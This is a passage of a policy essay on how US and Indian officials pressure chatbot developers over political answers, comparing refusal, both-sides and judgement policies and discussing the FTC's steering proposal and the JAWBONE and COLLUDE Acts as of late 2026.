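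American officials are pressing developers in opposite directions over discrimination. The FTC's proposal treats undisclosed tuning to prevent discrimination as possible deception, while Lawler and Gottheimer defend such tuning. The Office of Rep. Gottheimer gives two examples of what developers test for: worse loan terms for Black-owned businesses, and the stereotype that Jews control the banks and media. The stereotype is false, so a developer that removes it makes its model both more accurate and fairer. Lending is harder because a model trained on past decisions may faithfully reproduce old discrimination, and whether to correct for that is partly a moral choice. Making models more accurate will therefore not satisfy both the commission and the two representatives.

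Senator Markey's July 2025 letter to Google shows how quickly officials can end up pressing a company in opposite directions. He wrote that the government should not use its purchasing power to make companies adopt political viewpoints, and urged Google to fight the president's order on "woke" AI (Office of Sen. Markey (2025)). Masnick reports in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency for a quarterly "schedule of values" so companies would know which ideologies to support.

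Official pressure risks moving a chatbot towards the values of whoever holds office, and a moral minority with no senator or attorney general on its side has no such official to write to developers on its behalf. A majority's right to decide abortion law doesn't imply that its representatives should decide which arguments about abortion a chatbot shows to a person who asks.

### Three ways to answer one question

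A developer that expects complaints can have its chatbot refuse contested questions, present each side, or give the judgement that seems best supported. The question that started the Indian dispute, whether Modi's policies are fascist, illustrates the drawbacks of each approach.

| Policy | Reply about Modi | Official complaint it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Suggests a web search | The company is hiding information or protecting the prime minister |
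| Present each side | Sets out the critics' reasons for using the word and the government's reasons for rejecting it | From the government, that the chatbot spreads a slur; from the opposition, that it treats documented events as mere opinion |
| Give a judgement | Defines fascism, weighs the record and says how well the word fits | The company is taking sides in politics |

Developers still face risks if their chatbots refuse to answer political questions. Comer suspected censorship after Meta blocked its chatbot from discussing the Trump shooting. Refusal may also carry a legal risk in the United States. According to The National Law Review's summary of the FTC's proposal, avoiding controversial topics is one of the hidden aims that could count as deceptive steering. A developer could reduce that risk by telling users prominently which topics its chatbot avoids, but users who asked about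 Modi would still get no answer.

Presenting each side would not have satisfied Chandrasekhar, since the answer he attacked already attributed the word "fascist" to experts. It can also make answers worse. Anil Bandhakavi, of the fact-checking company Logically, told Scroll that standardised answers to sensitive questions can lose nuance and context. A fixed paragraph for each side would be a poor reply to a student who asked how Modi's government differs from Mussolini's.

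A judgement is the most informative reply and the one most certain to anger somebody. Bailey complained about a judgement, the ranking of presidents. But a judgement also comes closest to what the FTC says consumers expect, which is the best answer the system can produce. An American developer could follow the FTC's theory and then receive a demand letter from a state attorney general for doing so.

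For the Modi question, presenting each side is the best of the three options, as long as the chatbot states documented events as facts and presents disagreement only about whether they amount to fascism. "Fascist" has no agreed definition, so a verdict would depend heavily on which one the model chose. The approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected also favoured this format. For a question such as who won an election, presenting two sides would be misleading, and the chatbot should give the answer.

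Applying a policy consistently probably matters more than which policy is chosen. The minister would have had a much weaker complaint if Gemini had treated Trump, Zelenskyy and Modi alike under any of the three policies.

### Limiting requests to checkable errors

Without waiting for a law, officials could decide to request changes to political answers only when they can prove an error. Each request would be a letter that includes the prompt, the date, the full answer and the evidence, and states that it has no legal force. The five secretaries of state came close to doing this in 2024.

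The weak point in letting officials press developers about factual errors is deciding what counts as an error. Officials tend to present disagreements as mistakes, and some factual questions remain open for years. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government installing itself as "the arbiter of truth". Limiting officials to facts with an authoritative record, such as election calendars, court files and certified results, would avoid most of that objection. Complaints about slant would then have to rest on published tests that anybody can repeat, rather than on an official's letter.

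### Published rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of the rules their chatbots should follow on politics. Published rules let an official challenge a policy, such as one on ranking living politicians, instead of a single answer that the chatbot may have given by chance. If the developer later changes the rule, outsiders can see the change and ask why.

Published rules could also help in court. Under the JAWBONE Act as Cruz and Wyden introduced it, a judge deciding whether an official coerced a company would consider whether the official's message led the company to act against its own policies. A developer with no written policy would have trouble showing that it did.

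But published rules are promises, and a chatbot will sometimes break them by accident. The FTC might mistake such an error for deliberate steering. Comments on its proposal closed on 31 July 2026, and the agency has not said when it might issue a final policy, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Until it issues one, a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to publish less.

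### Public logs of government requests

The JAWBONE Act would require federal agencies to report their messages to AI developers, online platforms and broadcasters about expression on their services. Agencies would submit new messages to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would carry a summary of each message and identify any explicit or implied request to change content. Companies could use the same site to complain about an official. The bill's exemptions include classified information and messages that are part of a lawful investigation.

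The Cato Institute supports the idea but wants the public to be able to read the actual messages rather than summaries. That would be an improvement, because the difference between persuasion and a threat often depends on the wording, and an agency is unlikely to summarise its own message as a threat.

A log of requests would also omit what the developer conceded, and companies seldom publish their replies. Developers could address this by publishing every government request about political answers together with their response. Such a log could include requests from officials in India and Missouri as well as Washington, which no federal portal will do.

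### A right to sue

The bill's other main provision would bar federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing a developer, or attempting to, in order to change what its AI system produces. The bill defines coercion to include implying that unfavourable action is possible. People harmed could sue for damages, and the government would have to prove that any exception applied.

This would remove several obstacles that defeated earlier plaintiffs. The Cato Institute points out that plaintiffs would only have to prove an attempt, not that the company gave in, and that they could still seek damages after an official left office. A court could also let plaintiffs see internal government records for 30 days, or 60 at most, before deciding whether to dismiss the case. Cato worries that this could help weak lawsuits as well as strong ones. A chatbot user would still have to show a personal injury,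 because Congress cannot waive that constitutional requirement.

For chatbots, the larger problem is whom the bill covers. The American letters about particular answers came from members of Congress and state officials, not federal agencies. The bill as introduced does not cover state officials, and it doesn't say whether members of Congress count as officers of the United States. It does let state attorneys general sue federal officials on behalf of their residents, so Missouri's attorney general could sue over the kind of pressure that Missouri applied in 2025.

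The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Three Democrats voted for it, including Markey and Jacky Rosen, who had helped lead the senators' letter about Grok's antisemitic posts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the portal and the references to communications with AI providers. She argued that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could be sued, because no federal law forbids that answer. Cruz disagreed, and a request alone would not be coercion under the bill's definition. But the definition is broad enough that an employee of a department with power over the company might hesitate to ask. The committee rejected Cantwell's amendment by 15 votes to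 13, and Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

A second bill, the COLLUDE Act, takes the opposite approach. Sponsored by the Missouri Republican Eric Schmitt, it would remove Section 230 protection from a platform for content decisions it makes under government pressure, and would let people sue the platform for at least $1 million per decision. The committee approved a revised version shortly before Thanksgiving. The Cato Institute's *The COLLUDE Act Punishes the Victims of Jawboning* compares this to punishing a newspaper that drops a story because the mafia threatened it. The bill would probably also increase secrecy, since a company that admitted feeling pressure would give evidence to the people suing it. Its effect on chatbots is uncertain, because developers may have no Section 230 protection to lose.

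As of early December 2026, the full Senate appears not to have voted on either bill. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Cantwell would probably chair the committee in the next Congress, so a new JAWBONE Act might well protect broadcasters and social networks but leave out chatbots.
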